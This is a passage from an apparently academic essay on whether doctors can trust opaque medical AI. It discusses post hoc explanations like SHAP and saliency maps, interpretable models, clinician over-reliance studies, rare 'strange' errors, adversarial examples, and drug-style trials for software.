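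Rudin wants developers to build readable models, in which such a list is part of the calculation. The hospital's neural network needs a second program to produce the list afterwards, so the list is a post hoc explanation. People often call both approaches "explainable AI", although they raise different problems. A hospital that chooses a readable model needs to know how accurate the model is, while one that adds a panel to a network needs to know whether the panel correctly describes how the network reached its output.

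### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP, a widely used program for post hoc explanations, uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. It treats the patient's measurements as the players and the difference between her score and the average score as the gain.

If the alert used only lactate and heart rate, SHAP would estimate the alert's prediction without the woman's lactate value by filling in other patients' lactate values and averaging the resulting scores.

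| Values kept from the woman's record | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Lactate | 12% |
| Heart rate | 10% |
| Both | 31% |

Adding her lactate first raises the score by 6 points, but adding it after her heart rate raises it by 21. SHAP takes the average, 13.5 points. Her heart rate adds 4 or 19 points, which average 11.5. Together they make up the 25 points between 6% and 31%. With $n$ measurements, the share of measurement $i$ is

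$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\pi)\right]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all the orders in which one could add the measurements, $B_\pi$ is the set added before $i$, and $v$ is the average score when the program keeps only that set. Fifty measurements have more than a quadrillion possible subsets, so in practice the program has to estimate the shares.

An explanation can be faithful to a model by correctly describing either how its output responds to the inputs or the steps of its calculation. SHAP is meant to describe only the response, so it would give the same shares for any two models that always produced the same scores, even if they calculated them differently. Its description of the response is also easy to misread. In the example, 15 of the 25 points appear only when lactate and heart rate are both high, and SHAP splits those points equally between the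 two. If the woman had an ordinary lactate, her score would fall by about 21 points, not by the 13.5 that SHAP assigns to lactate.

### Heatmaps and randomised networks

A saliency map is a heatmap for an image. For each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 chest X-ray, the simplest method calculates how fast the pneumonia score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels where this rate is largest. A variant called Grad-CAM makes the calculation at a late layer of the network and produces blurry patches. Another, guided backpropagation, discards negative values on the way back through the network and produces much crisper pictures.

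A sharp saliency map can be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what the networks had learned. The simple maps and the Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but the guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. With another method, the positive and negative values no longer matched the original map, but the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

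Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks classified over 95% of the training images correctly, though they did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in a picture without using a trained model.

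Guided backpropagation did better in later work. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed when images contained two objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the output of a version of SHAP for neural networks also changed when the weights were randomised. Passing shows that a map depends on the model, but not that the map is right, and for an ordinary X-ray nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

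### What critics say post hoc explanations leave out

Rudin argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the network perfectly could replace it. This is a good argument against a second model meant to imitate the network on every input. It doesn't rule out statements that are true but partial, for example that the woman's score would be about 10% if she had an ordinary lactate level.

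Rudin's more worrying example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. A model that closely matches another's outputs can still explain them wrongly.

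Babic, Cohen and Savulescu object in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that explanation methods rationalise a model's output after the fact. LIME, for example, fits a straight-line model to the network's behaviour around one case. A straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, so the reasons LIME produces for one loan applicant's rejection may not hold for the next. Babic and other co-authors called such explanations "fool's gold" in *Science* in 2021.

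The 2026 paper adds a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In its example, John donates blood because he wants a convenient test for an infection. That explains what he did but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk. Babic and colleagues say post hoc explanations are presented as giving motivating reasons but don't, and don't give good normative reasons either. They want institutions to justify decisions instead, much as an appeal court assesses a judge's stated reasons without asking what really moved her. For a patient placed low in the queue for a kidney, the justification would cover need, the chance of success and fairness between groups.

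This applies better to allocating kidneys than to the sepsis alert. A score of 31% doesn't allocate anything, and whether to believe it depends on the evidence. Babic and colleagues require a model to be reliable as well as justifiable, and the alert's reliability has to be judged by its test record. One of their examples also supports the case for transparency. They imagine a transparent formula for allocating organs that penalises patients who drive a red sports car, to show that people can understand a system without trusting it. That's true, but people would know to distrust this formula only because they could read it.

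### Institutional explanations

Theunissen and Browning think doctors need a different kind of explanation, an institutional explanation of why a system is reliable and suited to its task. Adeyemi would learn from it what the designers wanted the alert to do, whose records they trained it on, how clinicians influenced the design, where the alert works badly and when the hospital will next audit it.

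Theunissen and Browning's main example is a neural network that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors thought this was wrong, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the prediction was accurate, because patients with asthma received faster and more intensive treatment. Theunissen and Browning argue that a post hoc explanation wouldn't have helped the doctors, because it would only have named asthma as the main factor. The doctors needed to know that the predictions assumed each patient would get the usual care for someone with their history.

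I would make the critics' case against explanations less strongly, because an explanation that named asthma would at least have shown the doctors what to ask about, although only someone who knew how the hospital treated these patients could have answered.

 

Another of their examples involves a woman whose cancer had been removed after gruelling chemotherapy. Staff told her a system predicted that another round would make a recurrence much less likely, and pressed her to accept it. They couldn't tell her which cancers the system was most reliable for or when anyone had last evaluated it. An institutional explanation could have provided this information, which a heatmap wouldn't have shown.

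Theunissen and Browning compare accuracy scores and heatmaps to a surgical consent form, which reassures patients only because they already trust medicine as an institution. But a vendor can write a persuasive account of a poor product, so a hospital should ask for audit results as well as the vendor's description of its good intentions. An institutional explanation also covers the system as a whole, so a doctor can't use it to find out why a particular patient's score is high.

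### The defence of post hoc explanations

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations only approximate what a network does, but argue that human experts' explanations often don't match the process behind their judgements either, and people rely on them anyway. Following Andrés Páez, they add that scientists gain understanding from models and idealisations that are literally false.

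On this view, the value of an explanation depends on what a doctor can do with it. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its inputs. If Adeyemi knows how far the woman's score would fall with a normal lactate level, she knows how much of the score depends on one blood sample.

The comparison with human experts is weaker. Adeyemi can ask a colleague follow-up questions, and she has learned whose reasons to take seriously. She could know as much about the panel only if somebody had tested it. Hatherley and colleagues also concede that explanations can make people rely too much on software. They suggest making doctors record their own judgement, or wait 30 seconds, before they see the output. These measures might help, but a hospital could use them even if the software gave no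 explanations.

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) define trusting software as monitoring it less, and they doubt that explanations give doctors good reason to do that. They think explanations might still give patients reason to trust the doctor and the software as a pair. That would be plausible if explanations helped doctors catch the software's mistakes, and researchers have tested whether they do.

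### Experiments with clinicians

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) describes a large randomised experiment in which clinicians in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Some predictions came from systematically biased models.

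The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that standard predictions with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't prevent the harm. The explanations should have made the bias easy to spot, because they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians were answering a survey rather than treating patients, and the explanations were based on images, so a list of measurements might work better. Still, this is strong evidence against assuming that doctors will reject a prediction when they see a bad reason for it.

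Other studies suggest that most of the benefit comes from the prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with predictions, and then with saliency maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%. The second increase, about 7 of 875 readings, wasn't statistically significant. The review rated only eight (15.7%) of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated fetal age more accurately with a model's predictions, but adding explanations didn't significantly change how much they relied on the model.

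Some studies have found that explanations help clinicians. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Julian Senoner and others in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions with saliency maps than with the black box alone. The radiologists were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. The benefit seems to depend on the kind of explanation and who reads it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites one experiment in which explanations of individual features helped radiologists more than comparisons with typical examples, and another in which only less experienced clinicians clearly benefited.

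A positive result can also come from the choice of cases. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation noted in the paper. In such a study, anything that makes doctors agree with the AI more often will improve their accuracy. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of correct advice from 80% to 90%, and of wrong advice from 40% to 60%. For a yes-or-no diagnosis and a model that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, doctors gain 90 correct answers and lose 20. If the model is right in only 600 cases, they gain 60 and lose 80. The explanations improve overall accuracy only if the model is accurate enough, and in both cases they make doctors worse at telling good advice from bad. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that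 persuasive explanations can create.

Doctors also sometimes give up correct answers when they use language models. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% of the time with a model's help. But when the model was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer only 64.6% of the time (95% interval 51% to 78%).

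Measuring over-reliance on AI requires knowing the correct answers. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) first reported an over-reliance rate of 15.6%, using the original labels for 50 images. The rate fell to 7.8% when the study used an independent radiologist's standard and kept only the 27 unambiguous images. On three images, 101 cases of apparent over-reliance turned out to be sensible agreement with the AI. In all the remaining cases of over-reliance, people had accepted the AI's failure to detect disease.

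### Whether readable models are less accurate

If explanations of black boxes help so unreliably, a hospital might prefer a model that doesn't need them. Rudin denies that this would generally reduce accuracy. She says that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data (tables of meaningful measurements) that has been carefully prepared. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped her team correct the data, which improved performance much more than changing the algorithm did. A model that predicts reoffending using three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors.

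Developers can find such rules by minimising

$$\text{share of training errors} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases, or 400 of the sepsis developers' 40,000 records. Finding the best set of rules can take a lot of computing and expert time, which is one reason developers choose black boxes.

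The sepsis alert's 50 measurements are structured data, so its developers should at least have tried a readable model. Babic and colleagues, however, count electronic health records among the data that require models too complex to interpret. Epic's newer sepsis model did beat its old regression, but hospitals had also adjusted the new one to their own patients, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy came from the added complexity. A regression can also have too many inputs to be readable. Rudin cites research that people can handle only about seven things at once, so the fair comparison for the network is a model with perhaps seven inputs rather than all 50.

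Interpretable models are harder to build for images because the brightness of a single pixel has no medical meaning. A logistic regression with 50,176 weights, one per pixel, would be simple in form but useless to a reader. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image analysis, but says developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. One option is a model that compares a new scan with past ones, so that a doctor can see which earlier scan it matched, though perhaps not why it treated the two as similar. Babic and colleagues warn that an equally accurate simple model may not exist for some tasks.

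Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. She also proposes a milder rule, which would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Even people who doubt her claims about accuracy should support the milder rule, because it would produce the evidence needed to settle the disagreement.

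### Finding faults and questioning a score

Post hoc explanations have been most useful to developers. In their work on chest X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps to decide what to test, then proved their suspicions with the edited images. But a later study by Adebayo and others, cited by Hatherley and colleagues, found that explanations may not reveal a misleading correlation unless someone already suspects it.

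A doctor can use an explanation to question a particular score. Rudin points out that if people make mistakes in 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. At the same rate, about 40% of patients would have at least one error among the sepsis alert's 50 measurements. If the panel lists lactate first, Adeyemi knows which test to repeat, even if the panel doesn't describe the whole calculation. Research cited in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an output less effort than blindly accepting it.

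If the hospital tested the panel, Adeyemi could use it to revise her estimate of how likely sepsis is. Suppose lactate is at the top of the list in 600 of the 1,420 alerts in the test set, and 288 of those 600 alerts (48%) are correct, compared with 192 of the other 820 (23%). If the difference remained among patients with similar scores, seeing lactate at the top would be evidence of sepsis, whether or not the panel described the network's calculation correctly. Until someone does that test, the panel may make Adeyemi more confident in the 31% without giving her any further reason to believe it.

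## Whether rare and bizarre errors undermine a good record

The test figures for the sepsis alert give only the number of mistakes, not what they were. In a 2020 talk, the philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that reliabilism is the wrong theory of knowledge for neural networks, because a mistake can be so bad that a low error rate no longer justifies belief.

### Roger and the hippopotamus

In Humphreys' thought experiment, a man called Roger looks at photographs and says whether they show cubes. He is almost always right, so people conclude that he can recognize cubes. But occasionally he calls an ordinary cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks these mistakes should shake people's confidence that Roger's beliefs about cubes are justified, although they hardly change his error rate.

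One way to fill in the reasoning is to compare the bizarre error with an ordinary mistake. If Roger called a slightly flattened box a cube, he would be looking at the right features and misjudging one of them. Nobody looking for equal sides and square corners could come up with a hippopotamus. That answer suggests that Roger has been using some other method all along, which usually gives the same results as recognising cubes, and nobody knows when it will stop doing so.

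A reliabilist can reply that a peculiar method is still good if it works. That seems right for photographs like those in Roger's test. The reply is less convincing for new kinds of photographs, since people expected him to cope with those only because they assumed he sees cubes as they do.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs apply the argument to medicine. They say people can usually ignore the nature of an expert's mistakes because people make similar mistakes themselves and roughly know what to expect. People lack this background knowledge about machine learning, so they have to consider the kind and size of its errors explicitly.

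A strange error is a mistake that a competent person would almost never make. Rathkopf and Heinrichs define it more narrowly, as an error that would strike people as radically wrong if they knew the truth, and that results from a change in the input they wouldn't notice or would think irrelevant. They imagine a program that distinguishes hundreds of neurological diseases and, because of some inscrutable pattern in the data, diagnoses meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour. Her doctor doesn't know the truth, so the diagnosis looks plausible to him. An obviously absurd output would be safer, because he would notice the error.

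### How often, how badly and on which patients

Rathkopf and Heinrichs also imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a model that is right in 990. The oncologist judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy, but the model classifies her as ineligible. A simple reliabilist would say that the model's classification is better justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that the model's error rate alone isn't enough to decide this.

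Suppose that doctors find 800 of the 1,000 patients easy to assess and the other 200 hard, and that the oncologist and the model are never wrong about the same patient.

| | Patients | Oncologist wrong | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 2 | 6 |
| Hard | 200 | 48 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |

The model and the oncologist disagree about 60 patients, and the model is right about 50 of them, or 83%. But only eight of those 60 are easy patients, and the oncologist is right about six of the eight. If this patient's case looks easy, the oncologist's claim is more likely to be true, even though the model is much more accurate overall. So bizarre errors can affect what a doctor should believe, and a reliabilist can accept this by using the record for disagreements about easy patients. However, six out of eight is weak evidence, since the 95% interval for how often the oncologist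 is right in such disagreements runs from about 35% to 97%.

A model that makes fewer errors can also do more harm overall if one of them is serious enough. Suppose each of the oncologist's 50 errors does 1 unit of harm, for a total of 50. Nine of the model's ten errors also do 1 unit each, but the tenth does 100, for a total of 109. A hospital that wants to minimise harm should then prefer the oncologist, although she is wrong five times as often. The model does more total harm than she does whenever its serious error does more than 41 units.

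This is a sound argument about action, but it leaves open whether a doctor may believe the model, which is right about 99% of patients however much harm the other 1% suffer. The same calculation would apply to a human consultant or to a formula that anyone could read. Some philosophers hold that people need more evidence to believe something when more depends on it, and on that view harm would affect belief as well. Reliabilists can also combine their theory with rivals such as evidentialism, which bases justification on the believer's evidence. Beddor pays particular attention to these hybrids in a survey of reliabilism. On such a view, a doctor who had seen the model make a bizarre error might have to consider that error along with the model's record.

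Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that a doctor who relies on an opaque system doesn't know that its output is true, even if he has evidence that the system is reliable, because from his perspective the belief could easily be false. But a belief can be justified without being knowledge. Someone with one ticket in a large lottery has excellent grounds for thinking it will lose, though many philosophers would deny that she knows it. Dr Adeyemi only needs a well-founded estimate of the chance of sepsis, which she can have without knowing that the system's output is true.

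### Durán's defence of reliabilism

Durán uses Humphreys' term SIS-errors (statistically insignificant but serious errors) for outputs that misrepresent the facts radically and egregiously but are too few to change the algorithm's overall reliability. Humphreys holds that even one is reason to stop calling the algorithm reliable. Durán worries that this demands more than any theory of knowledge can provide, and instead proposes conditions under which a user can keep, suspend or revise her judgement. He adds that Humphreys gives no test for telling SIS-errors from lesser ones, and assumes that the relevant experts will recognise them.

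One condition requires the user to check whether an egregious error was bad luck by running the algorithm again under similar circumstances. If the error recurs, she should treat it as systematic. If it doesn't, it may have been a fluke, and she can go on regarding the algorithm as reliable. Anyone can do this check, but it would be almost useless for the sepsis alert, because a network with locked weights does the same arithmetic every time. All its errors will recur except those caused by a temporary fault in the computer.

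Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a rerun is more informative, but it can also be falsely reassuring. If 5% of a model's answers to a question recommend a dangerous drug, one rerun has a 95% chance of looking fine. A hospital that asked the question 2,000 times a year would get about 100 dangerous answers.

Durán's condition for changed circumstances is more useful. A face-recognition program may work well until people put on surgical masks. He says its users should suspend their trust until the masks come off or developers adapt the program. A hospital can follow this advice when it knows which changes matter, such as a new laboratory method, but not when the important change is one people don't notice, as in the strange errors Rathkopf and Heinrichs describe.

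Another condition allows a user to keep relying on a reliability indicator until a better one that would undermine her belief becomes available, at which point she must switch. For the network that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces, the better indicator would draw on social, psychological and economic theories of crime. But people may find the better indicator only after the harm has occurred. Durán discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because a number in software reused from Ariane 4 was too large for the space available. It would not have been sensible to repeat the error to see whether it was bad luck, so he treats it as a case of relying on the wrong indicator.

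If an indicator was missing altogether, Durán relies on debate and scrutiny by the people concerned. NarxCare, a program that looks for signs of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a patient because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. A doctor could have found the mistake by cross-checking her medical history. Durán would keep such checks for critical outputs, because checking every output would defeat the purpose of using the program. Checking critical outputs would have protected this patient, but nobody would have a reason to check a low sepsis score.

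Durán admits that his conditions probably won't cover every case. They are reasonable rules for responding to a recognised SIS-error, but they do little to help a doctor judge beforehand how likely one is.

Humphreys suggested amending reliabilism to exclude strange errors from the start. Experts would measure how far each output is from the truth, and an algorithm $g$ would count as reliable only if, for every input $X$,

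$$d(g(X), \text{truth}) \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest distance they accept. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that nobody can know this holds for every input, and that the rule could exclude the more accurate of two models. A test can only limit how often the rule fails. If 10,000 independent test cases include no strange error, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, which would mean three a year in a hospital with 10,000 admissions. A safety engineer could work with that figure by adding a separate check on the outputs.

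### Tiny changes to an image

Much of the worry about strange errors comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. In the best-known one, published by Ian Goodfellow and others in 2014, a network classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99% probability after a change people could barely see.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program multiplies the brightness of each of an X-ray's 50,176 pixels by a weight, adds up the results to get $z$, and converts $z$ into a probability of pneumonia. The weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 1% of the range from black to white, and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. All the small changes then push in the same direction:

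$$\Delta z = 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 50{,}176 \approx 5$$

If $z$ was −2.5, it is now about 2.5, and the probability of pneumonia has risen from 8% to 92%. For a neural network, the attacker can calculate the direction much as developers do in training, but he adjusts the pixels instead of the weights.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move $z$ by only about 0.02. So adversarial examples don't show that ordinary noise often causes such errors. The program in this example is a logistic regression, which suggests that its vulnerability comes more from having many inputs than from having many layers.

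Finlayson and colleagues argue that medical AI is especially vulnerable to attack because medical data are scattered among institutions and hospital systems are hard to update. An attacker still needs access to the images and a motive, such as getting an insurer to pay for a treatment. This is mainly a security problem, and a good test record doesn't show how well the model withstands attacks, because nobody was attacking it during the test.

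Strange errors also occur without an attacker. ImageNet-A is a collection of unaltered photographs that image classifiers get badly wrong. Researchers chose the photographs by hand because classifiers fail on them, so the collection shows that such errors exist but not how common they are.

### Whether doctors make bizarre mistakes too

If one bizarre mistake were enough to disqualify a decision-maker, hospitals might have to disqualify some doctors. Surgeons have operated on the wrong leg, and tired doctors have misplaced the decimal point in a dose. Rathkopf and Heinrichs limit their claim to normal people in favourable conditions, but conditions on a busy ward at four in the morning aren't favourable. They are still right that human mistakes differ from an AI's in an important way. People understand how someone could confuse left and right, so a hospital can mark the correct leg before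 the operation.

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues tested a neural network and five radiologists on 400 hip X-rays, half of which showed a fracture. The network's AUROC was 0.994, and the radiologists' was 0.969. The network made only ten errors, but in one it missed a badly displaced fracture, in which the broken parts had clearly moved apart. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this an "inhuman error".

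The study's figures don't support the idea that only the network has trouble with easy cases. On the 74 severely displaced fractures, the network's AUROC was 1.000 and the radiologists' was 0.946, lower than their 0.982 on the nine subtle ones. The lower score doesn't prove that radiologists overlook obvious fractures, because the study counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a failure to identify one.

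The network's strange miss may also be less strange than it looks. An AUROC that rounds to 1.000 means the network scored almost every severely displaced fracture higher than almost every normal hip. If the missed fracture was one of the severely displaced ones, and the comparison used all 200 normal hips, it must have scored higher than at least 193 of them. The network would then have detected signs of the fracture but scored it below the cutoff for reporting.

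More worryingly, a radiologist who reviewed every error found that the network often failed on abnormal bones, for instance from Paget's disease. Six of the 400 X-rays showed such bones, and the network was wrong about three of them. Six cases are too few for a precise error rate, but enough to justify further tests. The overall error rate of 2.5% did not reveal this problem. Liu, Glocker and colleagues warn in *The medical algorithmic audit* that people may miss unpredictable errors entirely unless they look for them.

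### Severe errors in recent systems

A study of chest X-rays compared the severity of mistakes as well as their number. The Radiological Society of North America reports that a radiologist graded the findings missed in 1,961 X-rays without knowing whether AI or a colleague had missed them. The AI's mistakes were more serious on average. According to HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x ray*, the rate of critical misses was 2.2% for the AI and 1.1% for the radiologists. The rates of less serious but still clinically significant misses were closer, at 4.1% and 3.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

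A study of chest X-rays supports the view that error rates alone are a poor guide to safety. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* reports that when the AI's sensitivity was similar to the radiologists' 87.2%, it had more critical misses than they did. When the researchers set its sensitivity to at least 98%, it had fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports, and at 98% it could still correctly clear 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays. A hospital could therefore reduce the most serious errors by changing the AI's threshold, without finding out why it made them. The lead researcher, Plesner, thinks the AI's mistakes were worse because, unlike radiologists, it doesn't take the patient's clinical situation into account.

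*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and 4 clinical AI tools on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. Three physicians rated each possible action in a case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and an error counted as severe only if all three agreed. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test.

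Most of these errors don't sound like Roger's. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of a cancer drug, and one of the weaker answers advised giving the next dose slowly, along with other drugs to prevent a reaction. That is risky advice, but a human doctor might have given it. However, every model performed worse when physicians changed details that shouldn't have affected the advice, which is part of what makes an error strange.

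Wu and colleagues count a severe error as 24 times as bad as a mild one. By that standard, the imagined oncology model's ten errors would total 33 units of harm and the oncologist's errors 50, so the hospital should prefer the model. But Wu and colleagues chose the weights because they gave a stable ranking of the AI systems, so the weights don't show how patients would compare the harms.

The study also included 101 doctors, who scored higher with AI than without it but lower than many of the AI systems alone. The score combined the share of recommended actions that were appropriate with the share of appropriate actions that were recommended, weighted by severity. A higher score therefore doesn't show that a system makes fewer severe errors than a doctor. The severe-error rates may also be too high, because the program that marked the answers often treated implied advice as missing.

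The results of other evaluations depend even more on who does the marking. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led study that found unsafe answers in 5% to 13% of chatbot replies to real patients' questions. It also cites research in which different language models judging answers showed almost no agreement in their absolute scores. The marking program that Wu and colleagues used agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, probably because it only had to match each answer to a list of actions experts had already rated.

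Errors that a doctor shares with the software may be harder to catch than strange ones. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published cases, adding a clinician's reasoning to the question. With expert reasoning, every version included the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Misleading reasoning made 14 of them significantly worse, by an average of 5.4 points. So if Adeyemi tells a language model that she suspects a urinary infection and it agrees, she should trust its agreement less than its usual accuracy suggests, unless someone has tested it on cases where the doctor's first guess was wrong.

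## Whether medical AI can be tested and approved as drugs and devices are

Drugs can also harm people in ways nobody predicted, so researchers test them on patients before doctors may prescribe them widely. If the same approach worked for software, Dr Adeyemi's hospital could rely on an opaque alert for much the same reason it relies on a poorly understood drug.

### London's argument from drugs

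London argued in 2019 that critics hold black boxes to a standard medicine has never met. A structural engineer can explain each choice in the design of a bridge because engineers understand the relevant forces almost completely. Doctors know much less about disease, and they are often more certain that a treatment works than of why it works. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there, even though researchers had a theoretical reason to expect each one to help.

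His best evidence is the harm doctors have done by trusting such theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped it early because those taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

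These cases show that relying on an untested theory is dangerous. A defender of readable models could accept all of them and still want both tests and a theory, because the cases don't show that tests alone are safe. London replies that reading a model's associations falls far short of understanding a disease. One model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of hospital readmission. A doctor who can read that link still doesn't know what causes it, and may be tempted to act as if she did.

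London, whom people often cite in defence of accuracy, asks for more than a good test score. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks it has been tested on. He also wants prospective trials to compare it with standard care, on outcomes that matter to patients, before hospitals use it. By that standard, testing the sepsis alert on 10,000 old records would not be enough to justify using it on a ward.

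Babic and colleagues add that trust in drugs also depends on institutions. Millions of people take paracetamol although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. They trust such drugs partly because of trials and partly because they think agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) want to protect them.

### Which parts of drug testing carry over

In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that AI developers can borrow a research strategy from medicine but can't copy its procedures one-to-one. Drugs and learned models both depend on associations, with little theory and a hidden mechanism. Ratti and Zuchowski argue that these similarities don't justify predicting that randomised trials will work for models because they work for drugs. The shared features aren't what makes trials work, and experience has shown that trials work in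 spite of them.

The strategy comes from work by Jonathan Kimmelman and London on drug development. A molecule has a therapeutic effect only under the right conditions, so researchers have to find the dose, the timing, the suitable patients and the other treatments it needs, and how far each can vary before the benefit disappears. A doctor then uses this information to judge whether her patient is enough like the people in the trials.

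Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to collect equivalent information about software, and they call this information a learning ensemble. It would cover who can use the model, on what equipment and with what data, what the model is for, how well it performs, and why those performance measures were chosen. They distinguish what a device does from what people want to achieve with it. An electric screwdriver turns screws, but its owner may want to hang a painting. Similarly, the hospital wants to treat patients earlier by using the sepsis alert to calculate their risk, but treatment may not happen earlier even if every calculated risk is correct.

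Finding the limits within which a product works is the part of drug and device testing that is hardest to transfer to medical AI. Pharmacologists know which drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so they know to test those drugs in people with weak kidneys. Nobody had comparable knowledge of the COVID-19 X-ray networks. DeGrave and colleagues found that the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side affected the networks' output, and developers would have been unlikely to list that style as a condition of use.

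Biology also limits how far a drug is likely to surprise people. A drug's effects usually change gradually with the dose, similar molecules often behave alike, and animal tests catch some poisons. Even so, thalidomide, which companies sold as a safe sedative from the late 1950s, unexpectedly caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. An engineer has even less basis for predicting how a network will respond to a new scanner.

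Software has advantages that a drug lacks once a patient has swallowed it. A hospital can run an alert silently on its patients before anyone acts on it, replay a bad case exactly, and switch the program off within minutes.

### What a randomised trial shows that a test set can't

A test set of old patient records shows how often the sepsis alert agrees with the labels. It can't show how using the alert affects patients, because the doctors who treated the patients in those records never saw it. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance which wards get the alert. With enough wards, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If fewer patients then die on the wards with the alert, and the difference is too large to be luck, the cause must be the alert together with the way staff responded to it. Researchers can establish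 this, like an error rate, without knowing how the network works.

Trials of this kind can be enormous. Suppose that 20% of septic patients die without the alert and 18% die with it. Only 6% of admissions involve sepsis, so deaths from sepsis fall from 1.20% to 1.08% of all admissions. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ around an average rate $p$, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.0114 \times 0.9886}{0.0012^2} \approx 125{,}000$$

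admissions, and more if the researchers randomise whole wards, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. Many trials therefore measure something that changes sooner or more often, such as the time to antibiotics, and leave open whether patients live longer.

Véliz and colleagues argue that trials are also the only way to discover that an algorithm is causing overtreatment, the treatment of disease that would never have harmed the patient. They imagine an algorithm that rates how severe a patient's cancer is and has learned that people who live near a toxic factory tend to have severe cancers. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still rates local residents' cancers as severe, and some residents have surgery they don't need.

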